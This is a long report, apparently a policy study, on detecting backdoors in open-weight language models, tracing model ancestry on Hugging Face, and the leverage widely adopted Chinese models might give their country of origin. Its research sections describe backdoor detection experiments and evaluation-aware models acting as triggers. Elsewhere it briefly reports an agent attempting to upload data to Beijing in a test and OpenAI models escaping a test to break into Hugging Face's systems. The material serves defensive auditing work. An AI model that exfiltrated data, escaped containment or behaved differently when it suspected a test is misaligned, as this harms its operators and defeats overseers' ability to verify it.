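| Requests sent to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
| An extra request added | 6 of 15 |
| A very small change to the address | 0 of 12 |
| Harmful behaviours suggested by another AI model | 2 of 16 |
| Main backdoor, installed with LoRA | 0 of 48 |

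GPT-6 Astra detected the main backdoor in 40 of 47 copies (85%, with a 95% interval of 73% to 96%) and described the change correctly in all 40. The measured false positive rate was 2.2%, and the true rate is probably no higher than about 4%. When Bulut deleted the rows that showed the change, GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 copies, but when he deleted the same number of other rows, it still flagged 41. When the brief said that the new address was intended, it flagged only one.

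The result is still narrow, because Bulut designed the summary with the main backdoor in mind and it did much worse on most behaviours that were not redirects. He also did not test the method against an attacker who knew about it. Given the same pages, a short script that looked for new words in addresses caught as many backdoored copies as the AI model did. The script wrongly flagged 26 of the 320 clean copies, but the AI model's advantage over the whole comparison was not statistically significant.

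Running the models worked better than reading their weights. Bulut had the original and each fine-tuned copy process the six example tasks, then listed the words that the copy had become more likely to write. GPT-6 Astra used these lists to flag 46 of the 47 copies with the main backdoor and 41 of the 48 copies that used LoRA. It didn't need the trigger, because the backdoor had slightly changed the model's predictions even on ordinary tasks.

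In a small repeat on a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma, GPT-6 Astra read the weight summaries and flagged all nine backdoored copies and none of the 27 clean ones. The script flagged 17 of the clean copies because Bulut had chosen its cut-off on the smaller model, and it did not suit the larger one. An auditor with only one suspect model and no similar models to calibrate against would face the same problem.

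If one fine-tuned model in 100 had a backdoor like Bulut's main one, about 28% of the models his test flagged would be backdoored, given its detection and false positive rates. A model that passed would have about a 0.15% chance of being backdoored, down from 1%. That would make the test a useful check on a supplier, provided the buyer trusts the original model.

### When the original model is the suspect

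A backdoor that the original developer planted is present in both sets of weights, so it cancels out when an auditor subtracts one from the other. Bulut's method could catch a contractor who tampers with a Qwen model, but it would miss a backdoor that Alibaba had put in Qwen from the start. His clean copies would not help either, since they are fine-tuned from the same original and would have the same backdoor.

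An earlier release from the same company is a poor baseline for comparison, because it is equally suspect and may differ in almost every weight. Auditors could instead compare the model with one from an independent developer, as Jiralerspong and Bricken did when they found a Communist Party feature in Qwen that was absent from Llama. This method works for a slant that shows up in ordinary text, but a backdoor that stays inactive until a rare trigger appears would contribute little to the activity they compared.

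TrojAI's teams had some success with distillation. They trained several student models on the suspect model's outputs and measured how far the students' behaviour departed from it, on the theory that a backdoor would make them differ. Reese and colleagues count this among the most successful methods for auditors with few example models. The theory fits Mansurov's finding that students trained on ordinary text did not pick up their teacher's backdoor. The method takes a lot of work for a very large model.

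The remaining option is to judge the model alone, which is much harder. In an earlier test, Bulut gave an AI model 17 pairs of fine-tuned copies, each with one backdoored and one clean, and it picked the backdoored copy every time. When it had to judge each copy separately, it flagged only two of the 17. It often noticed the changed output but did not call it a backdoor unless it found a trigger.

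Bulut recounts that Zeng and colleagues had better results in November 2026 with models of 8 to 31 billion parameters. They planted backdoors by editing a few neurons near the end of the network, then let AI auditors inspect the weights and run the model. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the 114 edited models and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of the 103 unedited models that the team had downloaded from public sites, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two.

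The low number of false alarms is weak evidence of accuracy, because GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102 public models and declared none clean. Edits to a few neurons may also be easier to detect than a behaviour that months of training have spread across the network. Counting the flags on public models as mistakes also assumes that those models were clean, which an audit of an originator is supposed to establish.

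### What newer models change

Behavioural tests rely on a model acting the same way under test as in use, which has become less safe to assume. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic had already said that the model voiced this suspicion more often than its other recent models, and that this made its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

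If a model can tell tests from real work, that ability could serve as a trigger, much as the year did in *Sleeper Agents*. No secret phrase would be needed, and an auditor could run any number of artificial tests without setting it off. However, a model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently. These findings concern an American model, but in Ozerov's tests, Chinese models also reacted to the format of the questions.

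Tools that read a model's internal activity could compensate for this if they were good enough. Anthropic's interpretability team said in December 2026 that its methods for translating that activity into text were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, although the company uses them in some monitoring.

Newer models are also better at auditing. Google's Gemini 4 Argon flagged 42 of Bulut's 47 backdoored copies from the weight summaries, about as many as GPT-6 Astra, while a smaller open-weight model given the same summaries flagged none. The agent in *AuditBench* ran on a fairly weak model, and a stronger one might make better use of the same tools. But the models that people need to audit have grown too. The largest model audited in any of these experiments had 70 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as GLM-5.

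| Method | Access needed | Best public result | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Prompts and answers, and for the best tools control of the exact input | Right behaviour named in 58% of runs (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Rare triggers, and models that recognise a test |
| Investigation with training data | Weights and training data | Three of four teams found the hidden objective (Anthropic's 2025 exercise) | Most developers do not publish the data |
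| Trigger reconstruction | Weights | 36 of 41 backdoored models found, no false alarms on 13 clean ones (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Triggers based on meaning, and responses that vary |
| Probes | Internal activity while the model runs | AUC above 0.99 on known backdoored models (Anthropic) | No signal until a triggered prompt arrives |
| Comparing outputs with the original model | Both models, with the original trusted | 46 of 47 backdoored copies flagged, and 1 of 160 clean ones (Bulut) | Anything already in the original |
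| AI auditor reading weight changes | Both sets of weights, with the original trusted, and clean fine-tuned copies | 40 of 47 backdoored copies flagged, and 7 of 320 clean ones (Bulut) | Anything already in the original, and changes the summary does not display |
| AI auditor with one model | Weights and the ability to run the model | 73% of 114 edited models flagged (Zeng and colleagues) | Cannot confirm that a model is clean, and untested on backdoors from long training |

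## Auditing thousands of models and their descendants

Researchers testing a detector usually know which models are related and which have been altered, but someone auditing a whole ecosystem knows neither and has far more models to check. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) counted 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face, of which 97,940 had more than 100 downloads.

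### How models lose their ancestry

Hugging Face lets developers record which existing model they built theirs from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) uses those records to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. One tree begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and contains 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of them come directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 descend from two of those eighteen.

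A derivative's model card, its developer's description of it, is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards that mention automatic generation. These trees also leave out any derivative whose developer never named a parent. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) argues that most of the millions of public models are undocumented and "effectively lost".

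Some missing links between derivatives and their parent models are easy to recover. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports a test on 2,055 derivatives whose cards had lost the structured field that names the parent. A simple program that searched the remaining text for model names found the right parent for 54.3% of them.

More information disappears when a model goes into a product. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced models from Hugging Face into applications on the code-sharing site GitHub. Among applications using a model that came with its full licence and copyright notice, only 5.75% kept the notice. These notices are legal rather than technical records, but they are often the easiest clue to what an application contains.

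Some developers also have reasons to hide a model's origin. A start-up may want investors to think it trained the model itself, or may have broken the original model's licence. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of derivatives had a different licence from their parent, sometimes with looser terms than the parent's licence appeared to allow.

### What three American companies told Congress

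The House committees asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor coding tool, which Chinese models they used. Airbnb said it ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.

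DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the company had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run, its threshold for "non-trivial" use. But cost is a poor guide to how much a model matters, since a small model that decides which customers get refunds might cost less than $5,000.

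Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one. A company in their position would find no Chinese models in its purchasing records, even if thousands of customers used them every day.

Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship model, on a base model from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, IANS reports. Anysphere must have known what it had built on, but a business using Cursor might not have. All three companies could name at least the main Chinese models they used. Getting that information to their customers, and to those customers' own customers, is harder.

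### Searching every derivative

Suppose people are using 100,000 derivatives, ten of which somebody has compromised. A detector catches 90% of the compromised models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would produce

0.90 × 10 = 9 true alarms and

0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged models would be compromised, and the detector would miss one compromised model. If an expert needed two days to investigate each flagged model, investigating all of them would take about nine working years.

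The error rates invented for this example are optimistic. Bulut's test, in which an AI model read weight changes, wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean copies. At that rate, there would be about 2,200 false alarms here. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 11,000. Researchers would need to test roughly 33,000 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that a detector's rate was that low.

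A second detector would help if it made different mistakes. With the same error rates as the first, it would confirm about eight of the nine true alarms and only ten of the 1,000 false ones. The two detectors would probably share some mistakes, though, because both might react to the same accidental shortcut in a clean model. Derivatives can also inherit such a shortcut from a common ancestor, so one harmless shortcut in a popular Qwen model could produce hundreds of false alarms.

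The example assumes that someone tampered with each of the ten models separately. If an originator planted a backdoor, thousands of derivatives could carry it at once.

### Starting with the base models

If all 100,000 derivatives came from 50 base models, an auditor could check those 50 first. The same budget would pay for 2,000 times as much work on each model, and a 1% false positive rate would produce an average of 0.5 false alarms instead of 1,000. If the auditor found a backdoor in a base model with 5,000 derivatives, users of all 5,000 would have a reason to test theirs, although some derivatives might have lost the backdoor.

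But the auditor would have no trusted earlier version of a base model to compare it with, so the detector would probably miss more backdoors in base models than in derivatives. Auditing the base models would also miss all ten compromised derivatives in the example, because somebody altered them later. In the Granite family, two fine-tuned models have descendants of their own. A backdoor added to either one could spread to many other models, and an audit of IBM's original would not find it.

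It makes sense to audit base models thoroughly and check derivatives only for changes. Bulut's best method for detecting changes, comparing each copy's outputs with its original's, wrongly flagged one clean copy in 160. At that rate, checking 100,000 derivatives would raise about 600 false alarms, but checking only the 1,000 most widely used or sensitive ones would raise about six. Auditors first need to identify the base model each derivative came from.

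### Tracing where a model came from

Checksums are already routine on Hugging Face, so a company can record exactly which version of a model it downloaded. Some publishers also add a digital signature by signing the checksum with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who released the file and that nobody has changed it since. A signature would expose an impostor but, like a checksum, would not reveal a backdoor that the publisher had planted.

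Fine-tuning produces a new file, which needs a new signature. To keep the chain of signatures intact, each developer would have to sign its version along with the checksum of the parent model. Research tools can automate much of this. According to Erfan and colleagues, one of them, AIBoMGen, produces a signed inventory during training, including checksums of the files involved.

Such an inventory is called an AI bill of materials, after the parts lists that software companies keep. Free tools can generate one for a model on Hugging Face. Erfan's team used a generator from OWASP, a software security organisation, on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The inventories always had the required structure but often contained little information on the models' limitations or safety risks. *ES-Trace* (2026) explains that generators commonly take their information from model cards. If a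 developer leaves Moonshot off the card, the inventory will probably omit it too.

Tests that infer ancestry do not rely on the developer's honesty. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed one that only needs to send prompts to a model. It gives T short random prompts to a suspect model g and a possible parent f, then calculates how often they choose the same next token,

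μ = (1/T) Σ 1[f(x_j) = g(x_j)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two tokens match and 0 if they do not. Unrelated models also agree sometimes, so the test compares g with several of those as well. It reports a family relationship only if g agrees with f significantly more often than with any of the others.

On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, the test found 80% to 90% of the true relationships, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real. The share that were real would fall if auditors compared every model with every possible parent, since most pairs are unrelated. Nikolić and colleagues did not try the test on models whose developers had deliberately disguised their origin.

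Ancestry is easier to establish when the weights are available. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) compare patterns in the weights of models with compatible designs. In their main experiments, the resulting score perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantised descendants from unrelated models. Rewriting the weights without changing a model's behaviour did not change the score, though it defeated or weakened other weight-based tests. They also correctly classified ten public Llama 2 models, three as relatives and seven as unrelated.

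Thakur and Khoury's test treats distilled models as unrelated to the models whose outputs they were trained on, because they inherit no weights. That works well when searching for backdoors, which rarely pass through ordinary text, but less well when searching for political slant, because a model trained on Qwen's answers could pick up some of their slant.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a way to rebuild models' whole family trees, which could help buyers check the ancestry a supplier reports. These tests are still mainly research methods. Outsiders can sometimes trace a commercial product to its base model, as they did with Composer 2, but a buyer cannot count on that happening.

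### What published training data adds

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes fully open projects, which release their training code and data, from most open-weight developers, which do not. If a fully open model wrote worse code for one customer, its training data might show whether somebody wrote examples to cause this or the model picked up the association from ordinary web pages.

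Training records also make ancestry easier to trace. Later training examples tend to leave stronger traces in a model than earlier ones. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses this to test whether a suspected descendant's behaviour matches the order of the original model's training data. Only someone who knows that order can run the test, which normally means the original developer but could be anyone if the original model is fully open.

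A dishonest developer could publish clean data after training on something else. An outsider could check by repeating the training, but a common rule of thumb puts the work at

C ≈ 6ND

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6.3 × 10^24. On chips that each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, that is about 4.4 million chip-hours, or nearly $9 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The new weights would still not match the originals exactly, so the auditor would have to compare how the two models behave.

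If the developer also published snapshots from 1,000 points during training, an auditor could check a sample of the training for about 1% of the cost of repeating it all. The auditor would repeat ten randomly chosen stretches between snapshots and see whether each led to roughly the next snapshot. This would almost certainly expose a developer who had used secret data in half the stretches, but if only one stretch had been altered, the auditor would have just a 1% chance of picking it.

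### Who audits models now

CAISI, the US government's main tester, published five reports on Chinese open-weight models between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026). In June 2026, CNAS counted only three such assessments from the Commerce Department and complained that all came out weeks or months after the models. Britain's AI Security Institute worked with CAISI on the assessment of Kimi K3. These assessments cover a few prominent original models and provide little information about the thousands of models built on them.

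Hugging Face scans far more models, but only for malware and suspicious code, not for learned behaviour. It scans for code because some model files can contain programs that run as soon as somebody loads them. The scans can also miss conventional attacks. In July 2025 the company Pillar Security described a way to hide malicious instructions in a type of model file, potentially affecting 1.5 million files. Hugging Face declined to treat it as a security issue, according to Fedasiuk.

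Private companies do much of the remaining work. Several of the companies behind the studies of slant and insecure code also sell a remedy, which gives them an incentive to find alarming results. An auditor paid by a model's developer would have an incentive to find reassuring ones. Governments could reduce both problems by requiring auditors to examine a mixture of clean and altered models without being told which are which, as in TrojAI's tests, and by publishing each auditor's error rates.

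### Competing proposals

CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. It also wants the department to set testing practices for cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. Three days is enough to run prepared tests for political slant or weak safeguards, but probably not to find an unknown trigger in a very large model.

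For deeper testing, CNAS proposes a classified programme at the Department of Energy. Secrecy has an advantage, because chip researchers repeatedly built trojans that evaded published detectors. But it would also leave foreign governments and ordinary users unable to check the findings.

Fedasiuk puts more weight on disclosure. He argues that American customers should be able to find out where a product's base model was trained, and that regulators could require companies to disclose where they send users' data. He also suggests that the government require model-sharing sites to document where models came from and scan them for known signs of poisoning, and that Congress consider making the sites partly liable for what they distribute. Under his proposals, American cloud companies would have to keep out models that failed minimum safety tests.

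He opposes a general ban because people can download the same weights from dozens of other places, and a ban could cover thousands of derivatives whose developers have no connection to Chinese intelligence. He concedes that many customers would ignore the labels and that no certificate could guarantee that a model has no backdoor. Labels would still have told Cursor's customers about Moonshot.

Some companies retrain Chinese models instead, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1. Retraining can reduce a slant that developers know how to measure, but they have no equivalent way to confirm that it has removed an unknown backdoor. Retraining also creates another derivative to check.

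The House committees go further than Fedasiuk in some areas. Their 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials, a standard for recording where models come from, and systematic testing of Chinese models, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The committees would also exclude Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the exclusion would cover federal systems, with a narrow process for waivers.

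Exclusion is attractive because it requires no detector. A backdoor planted by a Chinese developer cannot directly harm an agency that runs no Chinese models or derivatives. But enforcing the rule requires tracing each model's ancestry, since a contractor could buy something like Composer 2 without knowing what it was built from. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the rule covered an American model trained on a Chinese model's answers. The rule would not protect an agency from someone who had tampered with an American model.

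DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model in a larger system could take six months, but that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. Chinese industry experts quoted in the state newspaper Global Times (*US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash*, 2026) said the lawmakers' inquiry was politically motivated and would raise costs for American companies and consumers. They may be right about the costs, but their objections do not address the concern about hidden behaviour.

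Congress is also considering a less restrictive approach. A bill that advanced in September 2026 would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). More alternatives would make it easier to exclude Chinese models, but American models would need auditing too. A European agency could reasonably ask for the same evidence about a model from Meta.

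### Safeguards that do not require finding a backdoor

A company that uses AI to write software can check all the code, whichever model wrote it. Programmers can review it, run security scanners and attack a test copy before release. If checks caught 90% of the hackable apps in Hirundo's study, the rates for the American and Chinese defence contractors would fall from 70% and 59% to 7% and 5.9%, and the gap would shrink from 11 points to about one. The company would also remove most of the flaws unrelated to China.

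That calculation assumes that the checks work equally well on every flaw. A saboteur would try to write flaws that scanners miss, and Booz Allen found that standard scanners already missed many of the flaws in its study. Important code therefore needs several kinds of check. A model of different origin could also review the code. It is less likely to share the first model's backdoor, though it may miss the same ordinary flaws.

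Companies can also limit what a model can do. In Cohere's test, the attempted upload to Beijing failed because there was no outside connection. An agent that writes detection rules rarely needs to contact arbitrary servers, so a company can allow only the connections the agent needs. It can also require a person to approve every large payment or data deletion. These limits work the same way whether a harmful action comes from a backdoor, a training quirk or an attacker's instructions hidden in a web page.

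They are much less useful against slanted text. A firewall cannot detect that a summary has left out China's internet censorship system, and few companies will pay somebody to fact-check every answer. For political subjects, comparing answers from models trained in different countries may reveal disagreements worth investigating, but it would not reveal an omission that all the models share.

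## How much leverage a widely adopted model gives its country of origin

A popular model could give its home country power even if nobody had planted anything in it, because people who depend on a supplier have to worry about losing it. CNAS argues that wide use of Chinese models creates dependencies that give China's Communist Party leverage over other countries. Political scientists have explained in some detail how such leverage arises, but they studied networks that carry bank payments and internet traffic.

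### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponized Interdependence* that economic networks tend to centralise until most traffic runs through a few hubs, and that a state that controls a hub can hurt others far more than they can hurt it. Many scholars of globalisation had expected international networks to spread power around, since countries that depend on one another can all harm each other.

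Hubs form partly because newcomers connect where others already have. In the simplest version of this process, which network theorists call preferential attachment, the chance that a newcomer connects to member i is

P(i) = k_i / (k_1 + k_2 + … + k_n),

where k_i is the number of connections that member i already has. A member with 20 connections is ten times as likely to gain the next one as a member with two, so the gap between them tends to widen. Many services also become more useful as more people join them. Anyone who wants to leave then has to persuade a lot of other people to leave too.

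Control of a hub can give a state two kinds of power. The state can collect information that passes through the hub (the panopticon effect), and it can cut others off from the hub or threaten to (the chokepoint effect). To use either, it needs legal or physical authority over the hub and the laws and agencies to exercise that authority. The United States, for example, had both for watching internet traffic, but it lacked the domestic institutions to make its technology companies shut other countries out.

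SWIFT, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, shows both effects. European and American banks set it up in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a rival system owned by the bank that became Citibank. By 2016 it linked about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

SWIFT refused to share its records with an international anti-money-laundering body in 1992. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained the records with subpoenas, which SWIFT found especially hard to resist because it kept a copy of its data in Virginia. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, banned messaging services for listed Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected the banks. Reconnecting them became one of Iran's main demands in negotiations over its nuclear programme.

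Farrell and Newman acknowledge some limits to their theory. The oil market, for example, has too many suppliers to have a single point of control. States that fear a hub's power can also build a way around it, as Russia began to do with payments, so each use of that power may weaken it. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose work the theory challenged, expected several hubs to coexist and imbalances to shrink over time.

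The theory is also better at explaining which states could use a hub to coerce others than when they would choose to. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, Farrell and Newman, 2020) collects other scholars' responses, including a chapter by Michael Mastanduno on the national security motives behind such coercion. Motives matter because a state that uses its leverage may lose the customers it depends on for that leverage.

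By 2025 other countries were using these methods against the United States. China had restricted exports of rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need, and the two governments announced a deal that June. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, Farrell and Newman treat that deal as the real beginning of an age in which Americans are subjected to what they had done to others. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Farrell and three co-authors compared the models with print and markets, as ways for people to draw on what others know. If they are right, a popular model's influence may come more from how it summarises the world than from anyone's ability to switch it off.

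### How dominant Chinese models are

The best-known figures on the spread of Chinese models measure different things. Hugging Face (2026) reported in March that Chinese models had accounted for 41% of downloads from its site over the past year, more than any other country's. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives a figure of 44.2%, from a study of only popular new models.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 of the main open language models. By March 2026, the Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and the American models had 723 million. In February, 70% of new derivatives were built on Chinese models, including 69% on Alibaba's Qwen, so the Chinese lead in derivatives comes almost entirely from one company. These percentages cover only derivatives that name a parent on the report's list and have more than five downloads.

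Counts of Qwen derivatives vary widely. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put them at over 100,000 in March. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report that counted 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 more appearing each day. Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 in August, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the difference arises because sources define derivatives differently. Hugging Face's count in March rose from 113,000 to over 200,000 when it included every model whose developer had tagged Qwen.

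None of these numbers measures how many people use a model. Hugging Face records a download whenever a program requests a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a bank that downloads a model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which need the least computing power to run in such tests, account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked.

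Sources disagree about what Alibaba's figure of 3 billion downloads covers. Fortune described it as a six-month total, but *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), published by CCPIT, a Chinese trade-promotion body, calls it a cumulative total across all sites. On Hugging Face alone, Qwen had about 2 billion downloads in 2026 by mid-August, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

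Some other measures come closer to actual use. OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, publishes how much text its most popular models process. By January 2026, Chinese models accounted for 72.7% of the open-model total. Open models are far less prominent in data on American business spending. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) cites figures from Ramp, which manages business spending. In July, only 6.1% of Ramp's customers that paid for AI were paying for platforms that serve open models, while Anthropic had a market share of 43.5% and OpenAI 39.7%.

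Spending data misses companies such as Airbnb, which runs Qwen without paying Alibaba. It may also miss Thomson Reuters, which built a model from Qwen to review documents, a task for which it previously used Claude. Even so, the figures suggest that Chinese models are the dominant base for building other models but still a small part of what American businesses buy.

Their lead is also younger than SWIFT's, and others led before them. Mistral accounted for 57% of new derivatives in December 2023, and Meta for 44% in August 2024. Developers do favour popular models, as the theory implies, but they have twice switched to a new leader within about a year. One reason may be that a bank needs to use the same payment network as other banks, whereas a developer can choose Mistral even if everyone else has chosen Qwen.

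### Why both effects are weak for a downloaded model

| | SWIFT | Model on its developer's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see the traffic | SWIFT, and governments able to compel it | The developer, and governments able to compel it | Whoever runs the model |
| Who can cut a user off | SWIFT, and governments able to compel it | The developer, and governments able to compel it | Nobody outside the user's own organisation |
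| What the user still has afterwards | Slower or costlier ways to send payments | No model | A working copy |

China has laws and agencies that can pressure Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, so it easily meets one of the theory's conditions. Its authority over the hub is less clear, because most people get open models from Hugging Face, an American company that Nvidia has reportedly agreed to buy for $12.9 billion. Although Chinese officials can tell Alibaba what to publish, they cannot order Hugging Face to refuse downloads to a particular country. People who already have a copy of a model can run it without going through any hub.

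Those copies normally send nothing back either. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company. Hugging Face wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the safeguards on leading commercial models blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own hardware, partly to ensure that no sensitive data left its control (Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*).

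An agent can try to send data out, as Qwen did in Cohere's test, but a model's popularity alone does not give its developer access to such data.

### How some of the leverage returns

Developers have much more power over customers who use a model on the developer's servers than over people who run it themselves, because they can change the model without notice or close a customer's account. Moonshot's income from its paid service has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3 in July, according to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026). The sums can still be modest. DeepSeek's revenue for the first seven months of 2026 was about $71 million, according to Nolan.

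American cloud companies can also host Chinese models, which can keep customers' prompts off Chinese servers. In August Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google over Kimi K3 and wanted up to 30% of the revenue. They had not yet agreed on data access and usage audits, among other issues, and those terms would affect how much Moonshot learned about foreign customers.

Licences give developers a legal hold over some downloaded copies. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and the House Homeland Security Committee reported in November that new licences were placing similar demands on some large commercial users. Such a clause could make a cloud company pay or stop hosting the model. It would have little effect on a ministry that quietly runs the model on its own machines, because Moonshot would have to discover the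 breach and find a court willing to act. Many earlier releases have much looser terms. For example, Zhipu published GLM-5 under the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the files.

The Chinese government could also stop developers from publishing new weights. Reports that it was considering export restrictions appeared in July. Uren thought the likely motive was fear of what the public could do with powerful models, and Mark Witzke, who studies US-China technology policy, gave Shen (2026) a similar explanation. But the Atlantic Council reports that Xi Jinping urged countries on 17 July to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights ten days later. In November the House committees still described limits on overseas access as something Beijing had reportedly considered.

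Restrictions would not affect anyone's existing copy, but Sharma argues that users depend on the next release more than on the one they have. How much that matters can be worked out roughly. A user who cannot get the new version can keep the old one or switch to another developer's model, and will presumably do whichever costs less:

loss = min(V_new − V_old, V_new − V_alt + S).

Here V_new is what the new version would have been worth to the user over some period, V_old is the value of the copy they have, V_alt is the value of the best alternative, and S is the cost of switching. Suppose the three models are worth $10 million, $9 million and $8 million, and switching costs $3 million. A user with a downloaded copy loses $1 million. A user who relied on the developer's servers has no old copy and loses $5 million. The first user's loss grows as the old copy ages, but it stops at $5 million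 because the user would then switch.

For many uses, the alternatives to Chinese models are probably good enough to keep China's leverage low. Six months after release, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had about 20 times as many downloads as Lambert and Brand's cutoff for the top ten models of its size. Chinese models are harder to replace among the very largest models. Nolan cites Hugging Face data showing that Chinese developers led on both size and ability among open models in nearly every month of 2026.

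### What it costs to leave

American lawmakers often compare Chinese models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small rural carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove the equipment. Approved costs then rose to $4.98 billion, so Congress had to provide another $3 billion. Sharma writes that the work is still unfinished after six years.

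Much of that money pays for replacing physical equipment while keeping phone service running. A company that wants to replace Qwen can download another model for free, but it then has to repeat its fine-tuning, test the results and adjust the software around the model. DoorDash expected this to take six months in its hardest case. The national total could still be large. If 5,000 companies each spent $1 million, an invented figure, the total would match the cost of the Huawei programme. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a renamed derivative is much harder to locate than a radio on a tower, so finding the models would add to the cost.

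The telecoms comparison is more worrying as a guide to how dependence builds up. In 2006 ZTE offered Ethiopia $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years, but Ethiopia lost so much bargaining power that it had to split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei to get some back. Sharma thinks China is now doing something similar with AI, by giving away the models and selling the chips, cloud services and training that go with them. The "sovereign" AI system that Malaysia announced in 2025 was a DeepSeek model running on Huawei chips. The government withdrew the announcement within a day, under American pressure.

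Switching away from Chinese models would be much harder if they worked well only on Chinese hardware. So far, they are only loosely tied to it. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on the day of its release, but moving a Chinese model to American chips takes only days. The developers of Southeast Asia's main regional models have also deliberately used both American and Chinese base models. Sharma herself calls today's dependency shallow, and her argument mainly concerns what happens if engineers and tools accumulate around Chinese models faster than users can switch.

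### A planted behaviour as a third kind of leverage

The panopticon and chokepoint effects both need a hub that people keep using. A state can't monitor or switch off an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, but a backdoor would be in every copy and so could still give the state some power over the model. States have planted comparable backdoors in encryption.

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. The company sold to more than 120 countries, and the agencies rigged many of its machines so they could read the users' messages. The BND left in the 1990s, and the CIA stayed until 2018. The *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the operation in February 2020, using the agencies' internal histories.

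The operation continued even after customers became suspicious. In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing about it, and held him for nine months. Several countries suspended or cancelled their contracts after the affair became public, but Iran kept buying. The Soviet Union and China were never customers, so the operation gave the agencies little direct access to their most important targets.

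The second precedent, Dual_EC, was a method of generating the random numbers on which encryption depends. The US National Security Agency (NSA) promoted it, and the American standards agency, NIST, approved it in 2006. A year later two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever chose certain constants in the method could have kept a secret number that let them predict its output. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 strongly suggested that the NSA had intended this, and NIST withdrew the method the following year. Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything.

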